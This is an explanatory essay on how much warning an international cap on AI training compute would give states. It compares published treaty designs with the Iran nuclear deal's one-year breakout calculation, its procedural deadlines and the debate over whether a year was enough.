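# Warning time from compute caps and what states could do with it

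## What a compute cap limits and what counts as warning

A compute cap is an agreed limit on the computing power used to train an AI system, or on the AI chips that anyone may hold outside inspection. Its advocates fear that very capable AI could escape human control or give one country a decisive advantage, and they would limit computing power because it is the ingredient of AI that governments can most easily see. One benefit they expect is warning, since a state that broke the cap would still need time to reach dangerous capabilities, and other states could use that time to stop it. How long the violator would need is a separate question from whether governments could do anything useful in that time. The history of nuclear inspection is more informative about the second question than anything in AI.

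### What inspectors could count

Developers train an AI model by having a computer process huge quantities of data and gradually adjust the model's internal numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, until its outputs improve. Engineers measure a training run by the total number of arithmetic operations it takes, in FLOP (one FLOP is one operation). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt work on superhuman AI, published a draft treaty in November 2025. According to its *Summary*, developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP (a one followed by 25 zeros) by 2025, beginning with OpenAI's GPT-4.

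Training with more operations (FLOP) has generally produced more capable models. Software progress, meaning better training methods that reach the same capability with less computing power, has also done this, so a fixed FLOP limit becomes less restrictive over time.

Chips are easier to monitor than training runs, which nobody can watch from outside the building. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the full text of the MIRI draft, argues that a cap is verifiable because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips. The supply chain is also narrow. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan fabricates them, and the machines TSMC uses come only from the Dutch firm ASML. Once sold, most chips end up in very large data centres that use a lot of electricity. For existing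 chips, Scher and colleagues would combine sales records, mandatory reporting, power monitoring, state intelligence, whistleblowers and inspections at short notice.

Chips differ in speed, so proposals count them in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100. Sixteen H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, and a well-funded university laboratory owns a cluster of about that size.

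A compute cap can limit the size of training runs or the stock of chips people have. A small enough stock also limits how large a run can get in a given time, without anyone inspecting the machines, because total operations equal the number of chips multiplied by their speed and by how long they run. For example, if each H100 sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, a plausible rate in real training, 16 of them would take about 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and about five years to reach 10^24.

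A cap on training runs alone gives much less warning than a tight cap on the total stock of chips. The chips that train a model can also run finished models for customers, which engineers call inference. If only runs are capped, a state may legally own an enormous fleet of chips used only for inference, and it already has the chips it needs on the day it decides to cheat. Inspectors might notice at once and still have little time to respond. Under a tight cap on the stock, the same state would first have to make, buy or hide chips.

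### Breakout time, usable warning and response time

Scher and colleagues raise warning time as an objection to their own plan. They concede that, because AI chips would still exist, a country that decided to flout the agreement might build superintelligence (AI that surpasses people at every cognitive task) quickly, "leaving little time for others to thwart them". If states instead decommissioned the chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild, and intervention would be much easier. The longest warning time in MIRI's draft therefore applies to a stricter cap than the one it proposes. The plan keeps the chips to preserve the economic value of existing AI, and relies on strong verification and the political will to enforce the agreement.

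To test such promises one needs fixed terms. Breakout time is the time from a decision to break the limits to reaching the capability they are meant to prevent. Usable warning is what remains of it after the others have found the violation, confirmed it and decided what to do:

usable warning = breakout time − (time to detect + time to confirm + time to decide)

Response time is how long a measure takes to stop or slow the violator after governments have decided on it. A measure is worth choosing only if its response time is no longer than the usable warning.

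Suppose, using invented figures, that a violator needs 12 months to break out. Inspectors take three months to notice, and governments take one month to confirm the evidence and two more to decide what to do. That leaves 12 − (3 + 1 + 2) = 6 months to act. A trade embargo that takes nine months to have an effect would be three months too late, but there would be time to cut the power to the data centres if that took one month to arrange. If the inspectors had needed eight months to notice, only one month would remain, and only the power cut would still be possible. A long breakout time can therefore leave almost no warning.

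It is hard to say exactly when the clock starts and stops. It starts with a decision that outsiders don't see, so some of the time passes before they can detect anything. It stops when AI reaches a dangerous capability, which nobody has defined as precisely as nuclear inspectors have defined their own endpoint.

### Where the idea comes from

This reasoning was applied to nuclear fuel long before AI. In 1978 the United States wanted to sell nuclear fuel abroad without helping its customers build a bomb. Reprocessing, the chemical separation of plutonium from spent reactor fuel, made this difficult because a country that holds separated plutonium has much less work left to build one. Congress responded with a test based on warning time, which is now in the U.S. Code under *Subsequent arrangements*. The test applies when American-supplied fuel would be reprocessed at a plant that had not handled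 power-reactor fuel by March 1978. Before the United States consents, the secretaries of energy and state must judge that the reprocessing will not significantly increase the risk of proliferation. They must give "foremost consideration" to whether the United States would receive "timely warning" of any diversion, "well in advance" of when the country could turn the material into an explosive device.

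The law set no number of days for timely warning, and a foremost consideration can still be outweighed. The requirement is weaker for plants already operating in 1978, for which the secretary of energy need only "attempt to ensure" comparable conditions. *U.S. Law, Advance Consents for Reprocessing and the "Timely Warning" Standard* (Greenberg, 2019) traces the US policy of giving some trading partners long-term advance consent, and describes the years from 1978 to 1996 as a systematic dismantling of the standard. Evidently, a warning standard can remain law after officials stop applying it rigorously.

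Another passage in the same law, the U.S. Congress's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978*, anticipates the subtraction more completely. It commits the United States to improving international safeguards to ensure timely detection of a diversion, timely dissemination of the information, and timely implementation of internationally agreed procedures. Congress saw that early detection achieves little if the information spreads slowly or no one has decided how to respond.

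The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites around the world, turned the principle into quantities. Its measure of the dangerous end point is the significant quantity, the approximate amount of material from which one cannot rule out a bomb: 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The IAEA, in its safeguards glossary of 2022, also estimates the conversion time, which a state would need to turn each material into the metal parts of a weapon:

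| Starting material | Conversion time |
|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days |
| Pure compounds of either, or unirradiated mixtures | 1–3 weeks |
| Either one, still inside irradiated fuel | 1–3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium, thorium | 3–12 months |

The estimates are deliberately pessimistic. They assume the state has already built its facilities, tested the process and finished the non-nuclear components, and they leave out the time needed to transport the material and assemble the device.

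*Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the IAEA glossary's rule that detection time should roughly correspond to conversion time. Under that rule, usable warning is close to zero, because detection alone may take up the whole breakout time. The American test was stricter because it required warning "well in advance". The IAEA's rule makes more sense as deterrence. The agency describes safeguards as both a warning system and a deterrent, since a state that risks early discovery may never try to cheat. An AI cap could deter cheating in the same way, but only if potential cheats believed that discovery would have consequences.

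Another feature of the nuclear system transfers more easily to AI. The IAEA's mandate covers diversion of nuclear material to weapons or "for purposes unknown", so inspectors who find material missing do not have to prove what it was for, as an article in the IAEA's bulletin explains. A limit in FLOP or in chips would likewise spare AI inspectors from having to prove intent. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran later set a political target of one year for breakout time.

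### Two published designs

MIRI's draft is the stricter of the two most detailed proposals. The United States and China would lead a coalition, sit together on an executive council that decides by unanimity, and set up a technical body to track chips and approve training. Its main limits are these:

| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training above 10^22 FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
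| Post-training (further training of an existing model) above 10^23 FLOP | Forbidden |
| Any training above 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden |
| Holding a cluster above 16 H100-equivalents | Only in a registered, monitored facility |

The ban begins at 10^24 FLOP, so states would give up training any model on the scale of GPT-4. By 2025, about 30 models had already passed ten times that threshold. People could keep using existing models. Inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to the chips, because the tools for checking their use remotely are immature.

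Scher and colleagues also want to restrict research, because it reduces the number of operations needed for a given capability. They cite a 2024 estimate that this number falls threefold each year. At that pace, the 16-chip limit would have to drop to about five chips after one year, and to less than one after three, to keep capability from rising. They expect any tolerable inspection system to work for only a few years at that rate of progress, and they worry more about a sudden jump, which might come with little notice.

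The draft also provides warning by requiring a state that wants to leave to give 12 months' notice. MIRI intends the other members to use those months to make sure the departing state does not keep the capacity to build superintelligence. This helps only if the government follows the withdrawal rules. If a government switches its data centres to forbidden training without notice, the draft allows sanctions and, as a last resort, narrow cyber or military attacks on the facilities.

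The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, presents the other design as a story. In *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 with the subtitle "Plan A", the United States and China strike a deal in 2029 that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2040* recommends the deal and forecasts only its later consequences.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, describes the mechanism. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, which is feasible because so few firms make them. They trace existing chips through customer records and by looking for big data centres, which are hard to hide. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could find 98.5%. The traced chips move to licensed sites that the other side's auditors may inspect, using monitoring technology that would take a year or two to get ready. Companies continue training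 there under a ceiling on capability, which both countries raise together until AI matches the best human experts. The countries then pause until they learn how to make stronger AI safe. The project calculates that a cheat using only the untraced 1.5% of chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

Plan A thus holds back software and capability while letting the inspected stock of chips grow. Forethought's critique, *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, estimates that the stock would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and a further hundredfold by 2040, with software progress paused from about 2030. It accepts that the extra computing power could help make AI safer, but warns that if the deal broke down, the chips would speed up an intelligence explosion, the rapid growth in capability that could follow once AI systems do most of the research that improves them.

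Measured by this subtraction, Plan A does well against a covert project, which has few chips, and badly against an open violation. A government that seized the inspected sites on its own soil would be detected within days, but it would hold a stockpile thousands of times larger than the one that existed when the deal began. MIRI's draft does not call for multiplying existing chips, but it leaves them in place, so a violator would still start with some.

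### Where things stood in December 2026

No international compute cap is in force, and some researchers are urging the leading AI companies to slow down without waiting for one. They call this pacing, which Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, defines as intervening to delay the arrival of AI of a given capability. As a first step, Lifland suggests that companies regularly report how they divide their computing power between research, safety work and serving customers, and that outside auditors check the reports. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies then change this division, in one example cutting research to increase capabilities from 66% of a company's computing power to 20%. Dean and Larsen believe thorough auditing could keep the error to about 6%, even if companies try to cheat.

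A treaty would need sturdier versions of such tools. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, finds that these are not yet ready to deploy. According to the survey, an agreement to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites.

At a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents and hold a dialogue in November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports the same two commitments from the Chinese side. The leaders parted without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). President Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve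 the American lead, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The same source also covers a November speech in which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release.

The incident channel is the closest thing the United States and China have to a warning system, but it is still mostly an intention. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements do not specify who would staff it or what would follow an alert. When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, they agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how that would work. The agreement does not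 limit chips or training.

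## How the Iran deal's one-year figure was calculated and chosen

American negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran started with a warning time and then worked out the limits needed to achieve it. The deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), was between Iran and six powers: the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. In these talks, breakout time meant only the time Iran would need, in an all-out effort, to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. It was weeks when negotiations started. According to Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020), the American negotiators had instructions to stretch it to a year and keep it there for a decade or more.

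### The arithmetic

Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, the kind of atom that can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb. Almost all the rest is uranium-238, which is slightly heavier. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235 to a few percent for most power reactors and to about 90% for a weapon. Engineers turn the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and spin it in centrifuges, which separate the lighter molecules from the heavier ones. One centrifuge changes the mixture very little, so they connect many in cascades. They measure the work of enrichment in separative work units (SWU) and rate each type of centrifuge by the SWU it delivers in a year.

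Most of the work of enriching uranium comes early. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about seven are uranium-235. If a plant kept all seven, it would have to remove about 810 of the other atoms to reach 3.67%, the highest level the deal allowed, about 965 to reach 20%, and about 992 to reach 90%. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) estimates that about nine-tenths of the total work is done by 20%. A stock of low-enriched uranium is therefore what the physicists Frank von Hippel and Alex Glaser call "stored enrichment work". A trained AI model is stored computation in much the same sense, and a state that broke a compute cap would start from the models it already had.

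The calculation's target is the IAEA's significant quantity, 25 kg of uranium-235. In a March 2015 fact sheet for the Washington Institute, Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, converts this into about 27 kg of weapons-grade uranium. Many analysts use 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium instead, but the difference is small compared with the other uncertainties. Heinonen estimates that producing enough for one bomb from natural uranium takes about 5,000 separative work units (SWU).

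For ten years the JCPOA let Iran enrich with 5,060 centrifuges, all of them IR-1s, its oldest and weakest model. Washington credited an IR-1 with 0.9 to 1.0 SWU a year, according to Heinonen and Henderson (2015), in *How to Make Sure Iran's One-Year Nuclear Breakout Time Does Not Shrink*. At the higher rate:

5,060 machines × 1.0 SWU = 5,060 SWU a year

5,000 ÷ 5,060 = 0.99 years, or about 12 months

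At 0.9 SWU the same sum gives about 13 months.

Iran could also keep 300 kg of hexafluoride gas enriched to 3.67%, and about 200 kg of that weight is uranium. Strategic Simplicity's *Coming Up Short*, a 2026 blog post with a deliberately crude model, shows how to count a stockpile. Each kilogram of 90% uranium takes about 40 kg of 3.67% uranium and 40 SWU, so 25 kg takes 1,000 kg and 1,000 SWU. Each kilogram of the 3.67% uranium takes 4.7 SWU to make from natural uranium. With 200 kg already in hand, Iran would have 800 kg left to make:

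800 × 4.7 = 3,760 SWU

3,760 + 1,000 = 4,760 SWU

4,760 ÷ 5,060 = 0.94 years, or about 11 months

The post assumes that the whole 300 kg is uranium and that Iran installs two more cascades of about 170 machines every month. Iran would then have its 1,000 kg after seven months and enough for a bomb after nine. Rearranging the cascades to enrich to a higher level would bring the total closer to a year, though this step is somewhat rough by the post's own account.

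The figure had been so much lower because of Iran's stockpile. Before an interim agreement in 2013, the Arms Control Association reports, Iran was running more than 10,000 IR-1s and had enough low-enriched uranium for half a dozen bombs. It also had about 200 kg of gas enriched to 20%, nearly enough for one bomb after further enrichment. Estimates of its breakout time were two to three months. According to Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Potential Before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement*, Iran needed 1.6 months with plenty of low-enriched uranium and 9,000 machines, roughly the number running in October 2015. Cutting the machines to 5,060 alone would have raised that to only 2.9 months, and removing the uranium instead would have raised it to 6.8. Iran had to do both to reach a year. Ernest Moniz, the US energy secretary who negotiated the technical terms, wrote in The Forward's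 *Negotiator Breaks Down Science of Iran Nuclear Deal* that Iran would reduce its low-enriched stockpile by 98%.

### Rival estimates

The US government's method is classified, so outsiders could compare their results with the government's but could not check its model. The closest comparison came from David Albright, president of the Institute for Science and International Security, who had modelled Iranian breakouts for years. Albright and Burkhard explain in *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks* that the institute starts with formulas for idealised cascades and corrects them using computer simulations and data from Iran's actual machines. The Arms Control Association cites a press report that the US government had a working cascade of IR-1 centrifuges on which to test its assumptions.

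Shortly before the deal was final, Albright (2015) confirmed the administration's one-year estimate for the centrifuges and stockpile it assumed, in Senate testimony titled *Evaluating Key Components of a Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA)*. Iran also had about 228 kg of uranium enriched to nearly 20%, much of it in powder, scrap and waste. American officials left this material out of their calculation once Iran had mixed it with aluminium to make reactor fuel, but Albright thought Iran could recover it. He pointed to Iraq, which in 1990 took four months to install equipment for extracting highly enriched uranium from research reactor fuel. Iraq would have needed about six more months to test the equipment and extract the uranium, but bombing in the Gulf War stopped the work.

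The other worry was stored centrifuges. The deal cut installed machines from about 19,000 to 6,104 and put the surplus in storage. The surplus included about 1,000 IR-2ms, each with three to five times the output of an IR-1, and Albright feared that Iran could reinstall them within several months. The think tank JINSA (2022) made a similar calculation for a proposed revival of the deal. By then, Iran had more advanced machines and more practice with them.

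| What Iran has to work with | Breakout time | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| 5,060 IR-1s, natural uranium only | 12 months | Wisconsin Project |
| All 6,104 installed IR-1s, natural uranium only | 10 months | Wisconsin Project |
| About 6,000 IR-1s and 300 kg of low-enriched gas | 12–14 months | Albright |
| The same, plus 50 kg of gas at nearly 20% | 10–11 months | Albright |
| Over 1,000 kg of low-enriched gas, plus 50 kg at nearly 20% | Under 6 months | Albright |
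| A restored deal in 2022, with advanced machines taken out of storage | 6.5 months | JINSA |

Albright's estimate in the third row is longer than the Wisconsin Project's for about the same number of machines, even though Albright also assumes Iran has a stockpile. The choice of model alone can evidently change the estimate by a few months.

Heinonen and Henderson reached seven or eight months by a different route, disputing the IR-1's output. Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic agency, had said in 2014 that the machines each yielded a little under 2 SWU a year in practice. Heinonen and Henderson assumed he was measuring by the weight of the gas and converted his figure to 1.3 SWU by the weight of uranium. At that rate, 5,060 machines would need about nine months to produce 5,000 SWU. Getting to seven and a half months requires adding the other 1,044 installed machines, which the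 deal barred from enriching uranium.

This evidence for a lower figure is weak because it depends on one official's remark and a guess about units. The inspection data that Heinonen and Henderson cite also show IR-1s occasionally reaching 1 SWU or slightly more. Iran's own figure in the talks was 0.66 SWU, which would make the breakout time about 18 months, but Iranian officials had reasons to play down the threat. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iranian Breakout Study Drastically Underestimates Time to Nuclear Weapon* rejects a much longer Iranian estimate, partly because that estimate counted only half of the installed centrifuges.

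The administration does not seem to have published a point-by-point answer to the seven-month figure. Moniz cited "exhaustive technical analysis" by the national laboratories. The objection that Iran could reinstall centrifuges got a more specific answer. Alan Kuperman, a critic of the deal, called it "laughable" to suppose that a cheating Iran would use only its 5,060 permitted centrifuges. Brookings' *Iranian Breakout Timelines in a Comprehensive Deal* agrees that Iran would use more, but says that installing, balancing and spinning up thousands of centrifuges takes considerable time, which the administration had included in its one-year estimate.

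The final text, annexed to the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)*, closed several of the gaps. Iran had to turn its uranium enriched to between 5% and 20% into fuel plates, send it abroad or dilute it, and for 15 years it could not build a plant to convert the plates back into gas. It had to move the advanced cascades at its pilot plant into storage, which addressed another of Heinonen and Henderson's objections. It also had to remove the pipework for the surplus machines at Natanz, its main enrichment site, and the IAEA would monitor everything in storage.

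But the machines stayed in Iran, and nobody outside the country knew exactly how quickly Iran could put them back into use. Salehi boasted in 2016 that Iran could restore its old capacity within 45 days, according to the Belfer Center's *Iran's Breakout Time Drops Below Administration Benchmarks*. A compute cap that put surplus chips into monitored storage would have the same uncertainty, since its breakout time would depend on how fast the owner could reconnect them.

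The one-year breakout time was also temporary, because Iran could begin installing better centrifuges after ten years. Albright understood from a negotiator that the aim was still a breakout time of six months in year 13. After Iran's confidential enrichment plan leaked, the Institute for Science and International Security (2016) estimated four months for that year. The 3.67% enrichment limit and 300 kg stockpile limit would last 15 years, after which Albright expected breakout times of only weeks.

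### What one bomb's worth of uranium leaves out

The calculation stops when Iran has enough enriched gas for a weapon. Iran would still have to convert the gas to metal, shape the metal into a core, assemble the other components, and fit the result to a missile. Former American officials have said that these steps could take about a year, according to the Arms Control Association. A leaked Israeli assessment from 2020 estimated six months for the uranium and about two years for the bomb. The later steps are easier to hide than enrichment and harder to measure, which is a fair reason to leave them out of the calculation. The deal's one-year figure was therefore much shorter than the time Iran would need to produce a usable weapon.

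One bomb would also be of little use. During the talks, the Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI) published a critique of the metric, arguing that a state with material for a single bomb could not test its design without using up its only weapon. Even two would give Iran a deterrent only if the test worked, and North Korea's first two tests had failed. The Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations*, which defends the deal, accepts the same facts but draws the opposite conclusion, because building several bombs would require more uranium, which would take longer and give others more chance to notice. The defenders have the stronger argument here, since setting the threshold too low makes the estimate cautious.

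FPRI's other objections are harder to dismiss. One is that Iran could build up its stockpile slowly. It would keep producing low-enriched uranium gas, about 100 kg a month by Albright's estimate, and would have to dispose of the excess to stay under 300 kg. It could let the stock grow and blame a broken machine or a late shipment, and no one would go to war over that. Albright's figures suggest that this would shorten breakout time slowly. An extra few hundred kilograms, which would take several months to produce, would bring it to about 12 months or just below. The danger grows once the excess passes 500 kg, or if Iran can also recover some of its near-20% uranium.

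FPRI also thought the calculation concerned the wrong plant. Natanz was vulnerable to air strikes, so if others were trying to stop a breakout, Iran would have to carry it out at Fordow, a smaller site deep inside a mountain. The critical period would then be the weeks in which Iran moved centrifuges into Fordow, and FPRI doubted that merely moving equipment would provoke an attack. The final deal banned nuclear material from Fordow for 15 years, limited the site to 1,044 IR-1 centrifuges and gave inspectors daily access. These terms made such a move easy to detect but did not settle how anyone would respond.

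The most general objection in the FPRI critique is that a long warning time may weaken deterrence. If Iran's rivals had only weeks, they would have to strike at once, and Iran would know it, whereas if they had a year, Iran might expect months of deliberation and offers. The Arms Control Association replies that breakout time measures capacity, not intent, so the important question is whether Iran's leaders find breaking out attractive. FPRI's reasoning would apply to a compute cap too, but it depends on the threat of an immediate strike being believable. A government with a year of warning can still strike in the first week, and it has other options as well.

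The one-year figure applied to an open violation and largely left out secret sites, which was its largest omission. American intelligence agencies had judged that if Iran decided to build a bomb, it was more likely to do so at undeclared sites than at declared ones. According to Defense One, breakout would take much longer if Iran used only secret sites, but usable warning could still be shorter. Michael Eisenstadt of the Washington Institute (2015) expected inspectors to detect a breakout at declared sites within one to two weeks, but thought one at a secret site might be discovered only when it was well advanced, if at all. The United States had learned of Natanz and Fordow several years after work on them began, though before either was operating.

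### Why a year

Officials justified the figure by the time they would need to respond. Heinonen and Henderson report that Washington considered a year enough to detect a violation and take diplomatic or military action, and Eisenstadt gives the same explanation. Wendy Sherman, the chief American negotiator, wanted any breakout to be so conspicuous and slow that it would have "no chance of success", a phrase Albright quoted to the Senate. None of these accounts divides the year into time for inspectors, diplomacy and military preparation, as one would expect if someone had calculated the figure from those parts.

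The one-year figure seems to have come from bargaining. Robert Einhorn, the State Department's special adviser on nonproliferation until 2013, wrote in 2014 that the limits should ensure a breakout time of at least 6 to 12 months. That April, Secretary of State John Kerry told the Senate that the administration would seek more than a year but might settle for 6 to 12 months. Common Dreams' *US Political Breakout Demand Could Derail Iran Nuclear Talks* (2014) reports both statements. By November Kerry was promising "a minimum of a year". Nothing in these statements suggests that officials had since learned that diplomacy or military planning took longer than they had thought.

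Gary Samore, who had coordinated arms control policy in the White House during President Obama's first term, gave a blunter explanation. FPRI quotes him as saying that a one-year breakout time was "what they need to have in order to sell the deal to Congress", and he said the deal had to be sold to America's allies too. Einhorn continued to think that a shorter breakout time would be enough. According to Iran International's *US Officials*, he said in 2022, when a revived deal was under discussion, that six months would leave enough time to respond to an open breakout, by force if necessary.

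Once the negotiators had settled on one year, they could trade the number of centrifuges against the size of the uranium stockpile. The United States had first proposed a limit of 1,500 centrifuges, and Iran refused to go so low. FPRI cites a calculation by Albright's institute that 6,000 IR-1 centrifuges with 500 kg of low-enriched uranium would also give a year. The Americans accepted more centrifuges and insisted on a smaller stockpile. *Timing bombs and the temporal dynamics of Iranian nuclear security* (Beasley and Mehvar, 2024) treats breakout time as a shared standard that the parties constructed in the negotiations, which let them link Iran's nuclear activity to sanctions.

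Physics determined the breakout time that each combination of centrifuges and uranium would allow, so not just any number would have served. The Americans wanted a longer breakout time so that they would have time to respond, but how much longer seems to have depended on what Iran would accept and what Congress would tolerate. Anyone who cites the Iran deal to support a one-year warning time for AI is therefore citing a political settlement. Whether a year was enough in practice is a separate question.

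### The deadlines written into the deal

The JCPOA's timetables for two procedures show how much of the year those procedures could take. The first procedure governed inspectors' access to places Iran had not declared. The second led to snapback, the return of the UN sanctions that the deal had lifted. Both went through a Joint Commission, on which Iran, the six powers and the European Union each had a seat.

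| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| **Access to an undeclared site** | |
| IAEA and Iran try to agree, counting from the request for access | 14 days |
| Joint Commission advises on what Iran must do | 7 days |
| Iran does it | 3 days |
| Total | 24 days |
| **Snapback** | |
| Joint Commission considers the complaint | 15 days |
| Foreign ministers, an advisory board or both consider it | 15 days |
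| Joint Commission considers the board's opinion | 5 days |
| Security Council votes | 30 days |
| Total | 65 days |

The 24 days began when the IAEA formally requested access. Before that, the agency had to tell Iran its concerns and ask for an explanation, and the deal set no deadline for this stage. After the request, Iran could not stall indefinitely by itself, because five of the Commission's eight members could decide what it had to do. The United States, the three European countries and the EU together had five votes. Albright had asked for access within 24 hours because he feared that Iran would use any longer procedure to hide or destroy evidence. Inspectors had daily access to Natanz, which Iran had declared.

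Snapback reversed the usual effect of a veto. When a party told the Security Council that another was in serious breach, the Council had 30 days to vote on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If no resolution passed, the old sanctions came back automatically. The United States, Britain or France could therefore restore the sanctions by vetoing the resolution, and Russia and China could not veto their return. The parties could extend the Commission's and the ministers' 15-day periods only by consensus.

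A party that invoked snapback over a minor breach risked losing all the limits, because Iran had declared that it would treat restored sanctions as grounds to stop keeping its own commitments. In testimony after the deal was concluded, Albright (2015), in *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA)*, asked Congress to require a range of lesser penalties, such as restoring some sanctions or blocking some exports, with full snapback as the last resort.

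Using the two procedures one after the other, with each taking its full time, would have taken the parties 89 days, or about a quarter of the year. This total excludes the time to notice a suspicious site and hear Iran's explanation. It also ends on the day the sanctions legally return, before they have cost Iran anything.

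## Whether a year was enough: the forecasts and the record

While the Iran deal was still being negotiated, its critics predicted that governments would fail to act effectively within a year. Its defenders replied that inspectors would notice a breakout early and that the United States could then bomb the plants within days. Events since 2018 provide only indirect evidence about both forecasts, because Iran never tried to produce bomb material as fast as it could, which was the scenario behind the one-year estimate.

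### The forecast that a year was too short

Hayden, Heinonen and Takeyh, in *The Iran Time Bomb*, made the critics' case most fully, in the Washington Post of 22 March 2015. Michael Hayden had led the CIA, Olli Heinonen had run the IAEA's inspections, and Ray Takeyh was a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. They described the response to a violation as a chain in which each stage had to finish before the next could start:

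| Stage | What would take up the time | Their estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the evidence | Intelligence agencies, the Energy Department and the national laboratories study the data until the director of national intelligence is ready to take a case to the president | Months |
| Talks between the IAEA and Iran | Washington shares what it can without exposing its sources; Iran disputes the evidence, bargains over access and holds back data and staff | Months |
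| The Security Council | Washington tries to persuade the other parties, including Russia and China, that Iran broke the deal and that they should act | "At least a few more months" |
| Sanctions | New measures start to hurt an economy that the deal had reopened to trade | No figure |

If each of the first three stages took three months, sanctions would have only three months left to change Iran's mind.

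Hayden and colleagues conceded that the United States could attack without UN approval, but noted that it had made arms control agreements with many kinds of adversary and had never used force over a violation. They also expected Iran to avoid giving the United States a reason to attack. *The Iran Time Bomb* predicts that any cheating would be incremental: uranium enriched somewhat too high, an unreported installation, some experiments in weapon design, and nothing big enough to cause a crisis.

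The chain could have been shorter, because governments can draft sanctions and move aircraft while inspectors are still arguing with Iran. The final deal, concluded four months later, also removed some of the delay by limiting access disputes to 24 days and allowing UN sanctions to snap back. But no agreement could set a deadline for the first stage, which depends on how long a government takes to believe its own intelligence.

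In *12 Months Is Not Enough Time to Stop an Iranian Nuclear Breakout* (2014), Emily Landau, an Israeli arms control scholar, expected more of the delay to come from disagreement. She thought governments would argue about whether Iran had broken the deal, and then about whether the breach was serious enough to justify a confrontation. Negotiators who had spent years reaching an agreement would not want to find that it was failing.

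An interim agreement with Iran, in force since January 2014, had already led to such disputes. When a Washington research institute pointed to evidence that Iran had fed uranium gas into an advanced centrifuge, American officials told Iran to stop. Iran replied that it would test the machines whenever necessary and that this was no violation. By March 2015 the Obama administration was calling the episode a "mistake", according to The Tower's *One Year Not Enough Time To Respond to Iranian Nuclear Violations*. Iran had also bought parts for its reactor at Arak in breach of UN sanctions, and American experts disagreed about whether that also violated the interim agreement. Landau points out in The National Interest that Iran had gone from several hundred centrifuges to 19,000 gradually, avoiding any step blatant enough to bring a harsh response.

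### The defenders' reply

Supporters of the deal accepted that a lot had to happen within the year. The Center for American Progress' *Nuclear Negotiations with Iran Reach a Decision Point* (2015) lists three steps: finding out whether Iran was building a weapon, deciding how to stop it, and carrying out the decision. It acknowledges that the IAEA's original inspections had been too weak to leave enough time for these steps, and relies on the proposed deal's more intrusive monitoring to detect cheating sooner.

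Crisis Group, which works to prevent wars, concluded in *Missing the point on Iran's nuclear breakout time* (2015) that there was little practical difference between a breakout time of six, 12 or 24 months. It argued that producing bomb material requires so much enrichment that inspectors would probably notice quickly, and even a trace of uranium enriched above civilian levels would alert them. Other powers would see a firm response to such clear evidence as legitimate. American forces were already in the Persian Gulf and could begin air strikes within days, with or without international approval. The paper added that Iran's breakout time had been under six months for the previous four years, and Iran had not rushed to build a bomb.

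Gary Samore, the former White House arms control coordinator, had made a similar point about force in January 2014. Iran Watch's *What Does a One Year "Breakout" Really Mean?* quotes him as saying a year's notice would give "more than enough time to destroy the facility".

Neither Samore nor Crisis Group relied on sanctions working in time. Some critics started from the same point but drew the opposite conclusion. An opening statement in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Dismantling Iran's Nuclear Weapons Program* (2014) objects that a one-year warning would probably leave the United States with only a military option. The two sides disagreed mainly about whether leaders would order an attack on the evidence they were likely to have. They were also partly discussing different events, because Crisis Group was thinking of a brazen breakout, while Landau and Hayden's group were thinking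 of small breaches.

### From a year to a week

The United States had insisted on a year of warning, but it was the first party to abandon the deal, when President Trump withdrew in May 2018. Iran was keeping to the limits at the time, and in January 2019 the director of national intelligence, Dan Coats, still put its breakout time at about a year, the Arms Control Association reports. Washington restored its sanctions and then tightened them under a policy it called maximum pressure. The remaining parties could not make up for what Iran lost, according to JINSA's *Leaving the JCPOA Behind* (2020).

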